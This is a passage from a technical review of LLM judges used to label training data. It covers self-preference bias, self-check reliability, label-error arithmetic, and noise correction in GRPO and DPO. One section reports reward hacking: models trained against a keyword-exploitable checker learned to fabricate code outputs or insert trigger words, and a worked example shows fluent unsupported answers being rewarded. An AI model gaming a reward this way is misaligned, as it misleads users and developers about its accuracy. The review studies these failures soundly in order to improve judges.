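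*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to score a judge's bias towards its own answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picked its own answer, minus the percentage in which a panel of three other models picked that answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons, and the panel preferred Qwen's in 54.5%. Qwen's score is therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it picked its own answers too rarely. Using Llama's judgement instead of the panel's would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself, because Llama picked Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of the same comparisons.

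Some of the preference seems to come from style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Style would also explain why a judge might favour its own text without being able to identify the author.

In another 2025 study, people provided the measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and rate all the answers one at a time, and three people rated each answer on the same scales. Leaving out a term for differences between the scales, their model of a judge's rating is:

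> judge's rating = judge's baseline + slope × human rating + bonus if the answer is its own + bonus if the answer is by a related model

The baseline measures the judge's general leniency, and the own-answer bonus measures its extra leniency towards its own answers. Suppose the baseline is 0, the slope is 0.8 and the own-answer bonus is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

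GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus of about 0.02, on a scale where most average ratings were between 0.90 and 1.0. The bonus is small, but as large as the gap between those two models' scores. GPT and Claude judges also gave a bonus to other models from their own company, so a developer who uses another model from the same company as an independent judge may avoid less of the bias than expected.

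Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured six qualities, including faithfulness, which they defined as reflecting the input without adding unrelated information. This is a slightly looser standard than support. The direction of the bias on faithfulness depended on the judge. Mistral Large favoured its own answers, and did so more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. People saw little difference in faithfulness between the models. However, the human ratings were a rough standard. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.28 over the six qualities, partly because most ratings were high.

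### How much of the preference is an artefact

These methods can still make a poor judge look biased. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If a panel would pick that judge's answers only 8% of the time, the score used by Chen and colleagues would be 42 percentage points, even though the judge has no preference for its own answers. They measured 41.7 points for the smallest judge in one of their tests, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters.

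Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured the probability that the judge voted for it. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measured the probability again. They counted only the difference as self-preference, because the second comparison includes none of the judge's own text.

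They reran four earlier studies this way, covering 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control. The results for Qwen2.5 judges on general instructions, based on answers released by Chen and colleagues, show how much the control can change the findings.

| Size of the judge (parameters) | Average probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (percentage points) |
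|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

With the control, the smallest judges, which were close to guessing, show no self-preference, although they look the most biased without it. The controlled results also show the bias growing with size from 7 billion parameters upwards, which casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' earlier conclusion that larger models are less biased.

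On news summaries, where the original 2024 finding was made, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. Each figure comes from only 59 to 173 cases, and GPT-5 decided which summary was better, but the results do not support the idea that the models favoured themselves on this task.

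However, the control did not remove the bias everywhere. On multiple-choice questions from a wide range of subjects, Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B one of 19. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared only answers that two outside models had scored almost equally, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not involve the judge's own answers. Across 20 models, the more capable ones often showed more self-preference, so a developer can't assume that a frontier model will judge its competitors' answers fairly.

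The control used by Roytburg and colleagues is right for measuring favouritism, but it hides errors that matter for labelling. A judge that has misunderstood a question may vote for the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. That vote appears in both halves of the comparison and cancels out, but the resulting label is still wrong. A judge can therefore show no self-preference and still repeat most of its own mistakes.

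### Picking an answer and checking an answer

Choosing between two answers leaves more room for taste than checking each one against a source. Suppose a passage says that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 but doesn't say that it is made of steel. A judge choosing the better answer might reasonably prefer "It is a steel bridge that opened in 1890" to "It opened in 1890" because it is more informative, but a judge checking for support should accept only the shorter answer. If the passage supports both answers, a judge checking for support can accept both, while a judge that has to choose needs some other reason to pick one, such as familiar phrasing.

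In Chen and colleagues' formula for a judge's choice, a small bias matters more when the two answers are close in quality. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the answers are equally good, δ is 0, and a bias of 0.4 raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

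The same formula can be applied to a support check, with δ as the strength of the evidence for "yes". If the passage plainly contradicts the answer, δ might be −4, and the same bias then raises the probability of a wrong "yes" from 1.8% to only 2.7%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they fit the near-zero effect in the Eval-Pair Matrix, where the planted errors contradicted the original passages. Selvam and Ghosh also cite a 2025 study by Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues that found no significant self-preference in fact-based answering from documents.

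The protection is weaker for borderline cases. When an answer paraphrases the source loosely or draws a plausible inference from it, δ is near 0, and a judge's bias toward its own phrasing could decide the verdict. Planted errors, such as replacing 48% with 35%, don't test for this effect.

Self-preference is a reason to build preference pairs from separate verdicts on each answer instead of asking a model which of two answers is better supported. Separate verdicts remove much of the model's opportunity to favor its own answer because it doesn't have to choose between two, but they don't help when it misreads a table.

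### Self-checks without a source

A model can also check itself using the yes-probability, which measures how strongly it leans towards "yes". Most of the evidence described here on this measure comes from tests with no source passage, where the model has to decide from memory whether its answer is true.

In Phalod's multiple-choice tests, how well the yes-probability worked as a filter depended heavily on the type of question, even for Qwen-7B, which was best at checking its own answers.

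| Qwen-7B's own answers | Hard reasoning questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all answers | 40% | 47% |
| Errors among the half with the highest yes-probability | 12% | 35% |
| Share of answers a filter could keep with at most 10% errors | 46% | 0.3% |

The filter would leave a good training set on the reasoning questions, but at the same error rate it could keep almost none of the answers to the misconception questions. A likely explanation is that a slip in reasoning may not recur when the model checks its answer, whereas a false belief learned in training produces both the wrong answer and the "yes" that approves it. Phalod acknowledges that this is a guess, since the two question sets also differ in other ways.

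The self-check may also be unnecessary, because a model that picks from a list of options already computes a probability for each one. On the misconceptions, this probability ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 67% for Qwen-7B's self-check. On the reasoning questions, the self-check did better, at 89% compared with 75% for the probability.

Prompt wording also affected the smaller Qwen-1.5B. Its self-check reached 55% on the misconceptions with the standard prompt and 62% with one that presented the task as an audit. On the reasoning questions, the two prompts gave almost the same result.

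Models also often fail to spot falsehoods that they have just written on request. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models rewrite true sentences with one wrong detail, such as "Ireland" for "Scotland". They then asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation. "Hallucination" here means a false statement, since there was no source to compare with.

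| Model | False sentences caught, direct answer | False sentences caught, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Reasoning helped because the model wrote down information it had about the subject before giving a verdict. It also made GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flag more true sentences, about 11% compared with 4% without reasoning, according to the published figures. With reasoning, the model caught over 80% of false sentences about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. It generally did better on subjects with more Wikipedia readers.

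Kadotani and colleagues argue that their false sentences resemble natural errors. As evidence, they hid the false word and asked the model to fill the gap, and it chose the same word 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance. In about 97% of cases, then, the model would not have made the error by itself. Its natural errors are probably harder for it to detect, because it is more likely to treat them as true.

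*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activations are a more reliable signal of correctness than its stated verdict. It used four open models with up to 14 billion parameters and questions about mathematics and film actors. Researchers often build such a signal, called a probe, by comparing the activations for correct and incorrect answers. But a model's judgement of its answers usually matches whether they are correct, so the probe may be detecting that judgement instead.

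Lu separated correctness from the model's own verdict by comparing correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for correctness should score the correct answers higher, but the probes often scored the wrong ones higher. When Lu built a probe on one subject and tested it on the other, it followed the model's verdict in all eight comparisons. A developer who adds such a probe to check a model's self-judgements may therefore be measuring the same judgement again.

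These failures should be less common when the judge has a source, because it can look up a fact it doesn't know. The best evidence is the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, in which giving judges the document raised their balanced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The judges in the Eval-Pair Matrix also caught 78% to 91% of planted errors, far more than those tested by Kadotani and colleagues. But the Eval-Pair Matrix used much newer models, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the source.

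Checking answers against a source also changes which mistakes to look for. A model that relies on what it already knows will accept the steel answer even when it is given the passage. A self-check that predicts truth well could therefore still be poor at filtering out unsupported answers, so any test of the yes-probability should include answers that are true but go beyond the source.

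## What label errors do to a trained model: theory and worked numbers

How much a judge's errors contaminate a training set depends on the judge's two error rates and on p, the share of answers that the source supports. Let s be the probability that the judge accepts a supported answer, and f the probability that it accepts an unsupported one. The false acceptance rate is then f, and the false rejection rate is 1 − s.

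### From error rates to training data

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, with p = 0.8, s = 0.9 and f = 0.4. Some real judges are about this lenient. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues found in *The RAT* (2026) that GPT-4o-mini had an s of 0.88 to 0.94 and an f of 0.32 to 0.43 on answers written from retrieved Wikipedia passages. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference, so some of those false acceptances were probably correct answers worded differently.

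| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Unsupported | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 840 answers, an agreement of 84% and a kappa of 0.50. A filter keeps the 800 "yes" answers, of which 80 are unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 20% to 10%. Of the 200 "no" labels, 80 (40%) are wrong. In general:

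> unsupported share of the kept set = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)
>
> supported share of the rejected set = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The judge accepts 80% of answers, which matches the true share of supported answers because its 80 false acceptances offset its 80 false rejections. A developer who compared only those two percentages would not detect the errors.

False acceptances matter more than false rejections in the kept set, where the ratio of unsupported to supported answers is (1 − p)/p × f/s. Lowering f from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the unsupported share from 10% to 5.3%, while raising s from 0.9 to 1 only cuts it to 9.1%. In the rejected set, false rejections matter more. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts the share of "no" labels that are wrong from 40% to 25%, while halving f cuts it to 33%.

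If the developer replaces the rejected answers with abstentions, at least 40% of the abstention examples train the model to refuse a question that the source answers. If the source also answers the questions behind half of the 120 unsupported answers, 140 of the 200 abstentions (70%) are wrong.

A second check on whether the source answers the question would help only partly. Von Däniken and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the retrieved passages contained the necessary information. It recognised 77% of the sufficient sets and wrongly accepted up to 19% of the insufficient ones. If those rates held and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 81 abstentions would remain, and 32 of them (40%) would be wrong.

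Label errors do less damage to preference pairs. If accepted answers are supported 90% of the time, rejected answers are unsupported 60% of the time, and the judge's errors on the two answers in a pair are independent, then 54% of pairs are in the right order and only 4% are reversed. In the other 42%, both answers are supported or both are unsupported. The model can't learn about support from these pairs, but it still learns from whatever else differs between the two answers, which may include a style that the judge tends to favour.

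### Constant error rates weaken the signal

If s and f are the same for every answer, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no gives a model whose answers are supported a share u of the time an average reward of

> us + (1 − u)f = f + (s − f)u.

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, a model that improves from 60% to 80% supported answers has its average reward rise from 0.70 to 0.80. The judge's errors halve the measured gain, but the better model still scores higher, as it will whenever s is greater than f. Statisticians call s − f Youden's index. It equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a judge at chance has an index of 0 and gives no useful signal.

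Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that writes several answers to each question and compares each one's reward with the group average. They treat training as a competition between good and bad answers, in which the share of bad answers, b, changes at the rate

> −η × (s − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²,

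where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If s is greater than f, bad answers die out. If s equals f, nothing systematic happens, and if s is smaller, bad answers take over. In this model noise changes the speed of learning and not where it ends, hence the paper's title.

A noisy judge can still slow training a lot. After a large number of steps t, the share of bad answers is roughly 4/(ηt)² with a perfect judge and 0.6/(ηt) with the judge in the worked example. By these approximations, reducing bad answers to 1% takes three times as many steps with the noisy judge as with the perfect one, and reducing them to 0.1% takes more than nine times as many.

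A real training run also stops at some point, and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that with a fixed penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, by an amount that depends on the penalty. For a model that starts at 60% accuracy, with a penalty weight of 1, their formula gives nearly 100% with a perfect judge and about 85% with s = 0.9 and f = 0.4. With a weight of 0.1, both end near 100%. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the gap in accuracy persisted in small models even with much more computation, so noise can do more than slow training.

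The pattern of random errors also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code and deliberately corrupted 10% of the test results. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when the corruption reversed every result for a question, and 0.864 when it affected individual answers separately. These differences are small and come from a handful of runs. The researchers also redrew the errors each time a question came up, so they did not test a judge that repeats the same mistakes.

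### Error rates that depend on style

The reassuring result above holds only if s and f are constant. Suppose instead a model can answer in a plain style A or a fluent style B that echoes the source's vocabulary, and the judge is much more lenient with B.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers supported | 80% | 60% |
| s | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| f | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76 | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89 |

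Training on these rewards favours style B, although its answers are unsupported twice as often. The judge does better than chance within each style, since s is greater than f in both columns, and the error appears only when answers in different styles are compared.

A supported answer in style B earns the highest reward, so a model that can always find the right answer gains nothing by inventing one. The damage occurs on hard questions, where an unsupported answer earns 0.20 in style A and 0.80 in style B, so the model gains a lot by learning to make its unsupported answers fluent.

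An audit before training could easily miss this. If 90% of the model's answers are in style A at the start, the judge is correct 86% of the time overall, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.31. After training moves every answer to style B, the judge's yes rate rises from 77% to 89%, while the share of supported answers falls from 78% to 60%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by altering an accurate checker for long sums. One version accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with an invented output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the model was trained with the accurate checker, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly opened its answers with it, and accuracy levelled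 off at 64.3%.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the word were initially better or worse than average, as measured by the accurate checker. Rewarding a common habit that went with bad answers led to collapse, while rewarding one that went with good answers led to a plateau. Rare habits that went with bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse result, apparently because it pushed the model to overshoot or undershoot.

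### Errors that the writer and the judge share

Misreadings that a model repeats when it judges its own answers do more harm than random errors, even when they are no more frequent. These repeated misreadings may explain some of the overlap in the ESG-Bench figures.

Suppose the developer repeats the filtering cycle, each time training on the kept answers and then filtering new ones. Assume that the trained model reproduces the mix of answers in its training set. In the random case, every unsupported answer has a 40% chance of getting a yes. In the shared case, 80 of the 200 unsupported answers come from misreadings that the judge always repeats, and it always catches the other 120. Both cases have an f of 0.4 in the first round and an s of 0.9 in every round, so an audit of the first round's error rates could not distinguish the two cases.

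| Unsupported share | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 10% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Shared errors | 20% | 10% | 11.0% | 12.1% |

In the shared case, the judge will again accept every unsupported answer that survives the first round. It keeps rejecting a tenth of the supported answers, so the unsupported share rises slowly. Real training would follow this pattern less closely, since a retrained model also makes new mistakes and stops making some old ones.

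More data helps only with random errors. If a judge is wrong at random about 10% of similar answers, about 90 of every 100 labels are right, give or take three, and the model can learn the majority pattern. If the judge misreads every table with a certain layout, the labels for that layout are all wrong in the same way, and another thousand of them reinforce the error. The judge accepts the wrong reading of those tables and rejects the right one, so s − f is −1 for them, whatever its average across all answers.

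*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes close to a direct test. According to Gupta and Joshi, it replaced correct reference answers with the trained model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With 50% replaced, five newer training algorithms did no better than standard GRPO.

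### A stricter threshold and its cost

The next table shows what different thresholds on the yes-probability would do to the 1,000 answers. It assumes that the judge's underlying scores for supported and unsupported answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that the normal threshold gives s = 0.9 and f = 0.4.

| Threshold | s | f | Answers kept | Unsupported among kept | Answers rejected | Supported among rejected |
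|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 0.98 | 0.70 | 924 | 15% | 76 | 21% |
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.40 | 800 | 10% | 200 | 40% |
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.16 | 592 | 5.4% | 408 | 59% |
| Very strict | 0.40 | 0.04 | 328 | 2.4% | 672 | 71% |

Raising the threshold lowers the share of unsupported answers in the kept set but raises the share of supported answers in the rejected set, so a single threshold can't suit both uses. It is better to keep answers above the strict threshold, consider abstentions only for those below the very lenient one, and discard the 332 answers in between or send them to a person.

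A stricter threshold discards more examples, but these are easy to replace by generating more. More seriously, the remaining examples are probably the easy cases, such as near-quotations, so the model gets less practice at summarising or combining several passages. A stricter threshold also does little about shared misreadings, where the judge may be confidently wrong.

Requiring a yes from two judges has a similar effect. If both have s = 0.9 and f = 0.4 and err independently, the pair has s = 0.81 and f = 0.16, and the kept set is 4.7% unsupported. If they make identical mistakes, the second judge changes nothing. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

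The threshold also needs attention when a developer trains a small detector on the machine labels. If the error rates are constant, *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) shows that the probability such a detector learns is a shrunken and shifted version of the true one, which in the notation used here is

> learned probability = f + (s − f) × true probability.

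With s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, a detector output of 0.5 means the answer has a 0.2 probability of being supported, and an answer is more likely supported than not only when the output is above 0.65. The detector can still rank answers correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which deals with telescope data, likewise argues that choosing the threshold is the only difficulty under this kind of noise.

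### Estimating the true share from a human sample

Solving the reward formula for u gives a way to estimate how many answers are really supported:

> corrected share = (observed yes rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The developer estimates s and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. In the worked example, a yes rate of 70% would mean that 60% of answers were supported. The raw yes rate overstates the true share of supported answers when that share is below f/(f + 1 − s), which is 80% here, and understates it when the share is above that.

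The estimate can be quite uncertain. If people label m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported answers, and the judge labels n others with a yes rate of y, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

> [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

With 200 human labels (160 supported, 40 unsupported) and unlimited machine labels, the corrected estimate in the worked example has a 95% margin of about ±10 percentage points. Counting the 200 human labels alone gives ±5.5 points. The correction is worth using only if the judge is much better. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.1, for example, the margin would be ±3.9 points. When Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on human preferences between chatbots, human labels alone were more precise than the correction for all seven. On an easier benchmark, the correction with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge was more precise than human labels alone.

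An alternative, PPI++, starts from the human average and uses the machine labels only to adjust it, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. With a well-chosen weight, it would give about ±4.8 points in the worked example, a modest gain over ±5.5. When von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 machine labels to 200 human ones in their own statistical model, the interval for the share of correct answers narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.5 points, and the average error barely changed. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator behind PPI++ becomes biased if the share of good answers differs between the human sample and the new data, while their own correction stays valid as long as s and f do not change.

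That last condition may not hold during training, because training is meant to change the answers. In the example with two styles, a developer might measure s = 0.90 and f = 0.31 before training and apply them to the later yes rate of 89%. The corrected share would be 98%, which is further from the true share of 60% than the uncorrected 89%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on biology questions. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, s − f was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the values were 0.38 and 0.09, so Gemma judging a related model can't be the only cause. Using the same pair of error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler advises measuring s − f separately for each model and distrusting any correction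 when s − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

### Correcting the loss or the reward

The corrected share repairs an average and leaves every individual label as it was. To correct the training itself, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, changed the loss, the penalty that a model receives for a wrong prediction. Let L(yes) be the loss if the true label is yes and L(no) the loss if it is no. In the notation used here, the version written out in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) is:

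> loss for a "yes" label = [(1 − f) L(yes) − (1 − s) L(no)] / (s − f)
>
> loss for a "no" label = [s L(no) − f L(yes)] / (s − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, the two losses are 1.2 L(yes) − 0.2 L(no) and 1.8 L(no) − 0.8 L(yes). A supported answer gets the first loss 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, which averages to exactly L(yes). For an unsupported answer, the average is L(no). The model therefore learns, on average, what it would have learned from perfect labels, but with more random variation.

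This suits a small detector that predicts yes or no. It is awkward for a model that learns to write by imitation, because accepted answers would get a weight of 1.2 and rejected ones a weight of −0.8. A negative weight pushes an answer's probability down without limit, which can make training unstable.

El Mansouri and colleagues apply the idea to rewards, replacing each reward r with (r − f)/(s − f). A yes then receives a reward of 1.2 and a no receives −0.8. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and would cancel this change, so they also adjust the rescaling. In a test on school mathematics with 30% false acceptances and 40% false rejections, Qwen3-0.6B reached 62.2% without the correction, 68.3% with it and 74.3% with perfect rewards. With real reward models, the gains were 2 to 7 points when training used a version of GRPO without the rescaling.

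Part of that gain may come from larger differences between rewards. If s and f are constant, the correction only doubles those differences in the worked example, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty. It can't change which answers the judge scores higher, so it would leave style B ahead of style A. Gupta and Joshi also report that a related correction failed on wrong labels copied from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

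The measured rates may be wrong as well. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them from nearly 1,500 examples and made the incorrect half by changing numbers in correct answers. If these planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the estimated f is too low.

### Where to spend the human labels

The most useful audit of a filter is to have a person label 200 randomly chosen answers from the kept set, which doesn't require knowing s or f. If 20 are unsupported, the contamination is 10%, give or take about 4 points. The annotator can also label a separate sample of the rejected answers and record whether the source answers each question, to estimate how many would make bad abstentions.

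Human labelling mistakes distort estimates of the judge's error rates more than one might expect. If annotators mislabel 5% of answers at random in the worked example, 40 of the 230 answers they call unsupported are in fact supported, and the estimate of the judge's f is 0.49 instead of the true 0.40. Having two people label each answer and resolve any disagreements is therefore worth the expense, especially when unsupported answers are rare.

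An average can also hide where the errors are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests that accepted some wrong programs. Accepting them did little harm overall, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs were concentrated in tasks the researchers could identify in advance. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false acceptances. For support labels, the equivalent is to sample separately by answer length, question type and style, and look for groups where the judge is unusually lenient.

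The audit also needs repeating as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted 32% of incorrect answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a strong one. If accurate labels are available during training, they can also replace the judge's labels on some steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the accurate checker on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two, which would be expensive if a person had to do the checking.

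## Fine-tuning on a fixed set of machine-made labels

The calculations in the last section show how label errors could affect a trained model. Published training runs show what happens in practice, although few measured how accurate their labels were. In the runs described here, a machine labelled a set of answers before training, and the model then learned from that fixed set.

### Training on the model's own "True"

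An early statement of the method comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, who trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on their own verdicts. They wanted fewer false statements, so hallucination here means falsehood. The models judged from memory, without a source passage. For biographies, the procedure had five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
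2. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits each answer into single claims and writes a question to go with each claim.
3. The model judges the claim as a proposed answer to its question, and P(True) becomes the claim's score.
4. An answer's score is the average over its claims. The researchers pair each top-scoring answer with each of the others.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

Averaging is more lenient than requiring every claim to pass. An answer with nine claims at 0.95 and one almost certain error at 0.05 averages 0.86, so it beats an answer whose two claims both score 0.80.

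For each pair, DPO minimises

> loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] ),

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may drift. The judge's scores affect only which answer is w and which is l. A pair with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 therefore counts as much as one with 0.95 and 0.20, even though its order is much more likely to be wrong.

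The models assigned high probabilities to "True" too often, so Zhang and colleagues added a stage to train the judge. They sampled answers to questions with known answers, and a separate entailment model compared each sampled answer with the reference. The judge then learned to choose "True" for correct answers and "False" for wrong ones. This stage used about 82,000 prompts, so improving the judge required many reference answers, even though the labels it later produced did not.

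The table shows each original model, then the same model trained on labels from the untrained and the trained self-judge.

| | Llama: original | Untrained judge | Trained judge | Llama 2: original | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 25.6% | 36.6% | 45.5% | 28.9% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Short answers both true and informative | 26.9% | 41.5% | 45.8% | 39.0% | 41.1% | 53.4% |
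| Share of biography facts that are correct | 30.7% | 31.3% | 38.3% | 40.5% | 42.7% | 46.5% |
| Wrong facts per biography | 16.9 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 14.4 |

A fine-tuned GPT-3 scored the short answers, and FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, scored the biographies, so the self-judge did not score its own results. Training the judge clearly helped with the biographies. A larger share of the facts in Llama 2's biographies were correct, but the biographies also became longer and contained more wrong facts than before.

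With the untrained judge, Llama 2's short answers were true less often (44.5%, down from 50.4%) but informative more often, which is the only reason the combined measure rose.

The multiple-choice gains are less clearly due to accurate labels. On questions from the same benchmark, Llama 2's untrained self-judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 51% of the time, close to chance. Training on its labels still raised accuracy from 29% to 43%. Two other ways of choosing the preferred answers, both based on agreement between samples, gave 42% and 41%. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with the task. A run with randomly ordered pairs would test this, but the main comparisons don't include one.

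### A better judge with the same recipes

*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a better judge improves the trained model. Its judge, FenCE, is Llama 3 8B trained on public data sets in which people had marked whether documents supported claims. FenCE's balanced accuracy over ten test sets was 74.7%, compared with 66.4% for the original Llama 3 8B.

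They then used three existing recipes to train Llama 3 8B to write biographies from memory. They ran each recipe once with the original model as its own judge and once with FenCE as the judge. The table shows the share of facts that were correct, which was 51.0% before training.

| Recipe | Original model as judge | FenCE as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the highest-scoring answer | 52.5% | 56.3% |
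| Prefer a corrected answer to the original | 57.2% | 58.9% |
| Prefer the higher-scoring of two answers | 58.5% | 60.9% |

FenCE added between 1.7 and 3.7 points. The model's own labels had already provided most of the gain with the two preference recipes, but most of the gain with imitation came from FenCE, the better judge. This may be because a model trained by imitation learns every error in the chosen answer, while a model trained on preference pairs learns only the difference between two answers. The FenCE runs also used web search, Wikipedia and a database of facts to find evidence, so better evidence may explain part of the difference.

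The full method of Xie and colleagues reached 65.4%. The researchers ask the model whether a false claim is factual. If it answers "unknown", they take this as a sign that it lacks information about the subject and delete the claim. Otherwise, they correct it. They delete some claims because training a model to state facts it has barely learned may teach it to guess. Deleting these claims instead of correcting them added about one point.

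Of the studies described here, FenCE comes closest to comparing self-made labels with human ones, but its labels came from a machine judge trained on human judgements. To support the ESG-Bench claim about proxy labels, a study would have to train a model twice on the same answers, once with its own labels and once with human labels, and none of these studies did so.

### Labels made against retrieved passages

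The biographies came from memory, but many applications give the model a source. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes *AGREE*, a method from Google Cloud and the University of Texas at Austin that uses the source both to write the answers and to label them. The researchers gave a model five retrieved passages and had it write several answers to each question. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters then checked each sentence against the passages and added a citation if a passage supported it.

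For each question, the answer with the highest average support became a target for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers kept the answer's unsupported sentences and added a statement to the target that listed them, so the model learned to point out what it could not support. The training used 4,500 questions and no reference answers.

The baseline was the same model with worked examples in its prompt. The main measure was citation recall, roughly the share of sentences supported by their cited passages.

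| Test questions | text-bison: prompted | text-bison: trained | Llama 2 13B: prompted | Llama 2 13B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 52% | 68% | 43% | 51% |
| Questions needing several facts | 14% | 33% | 21% | 26% |
| Ambiguous questions | 47% | 66% | 38% | 50% |
| Questions with many answers | 23% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Customer service | 30% | 56% | 31% | 51% |

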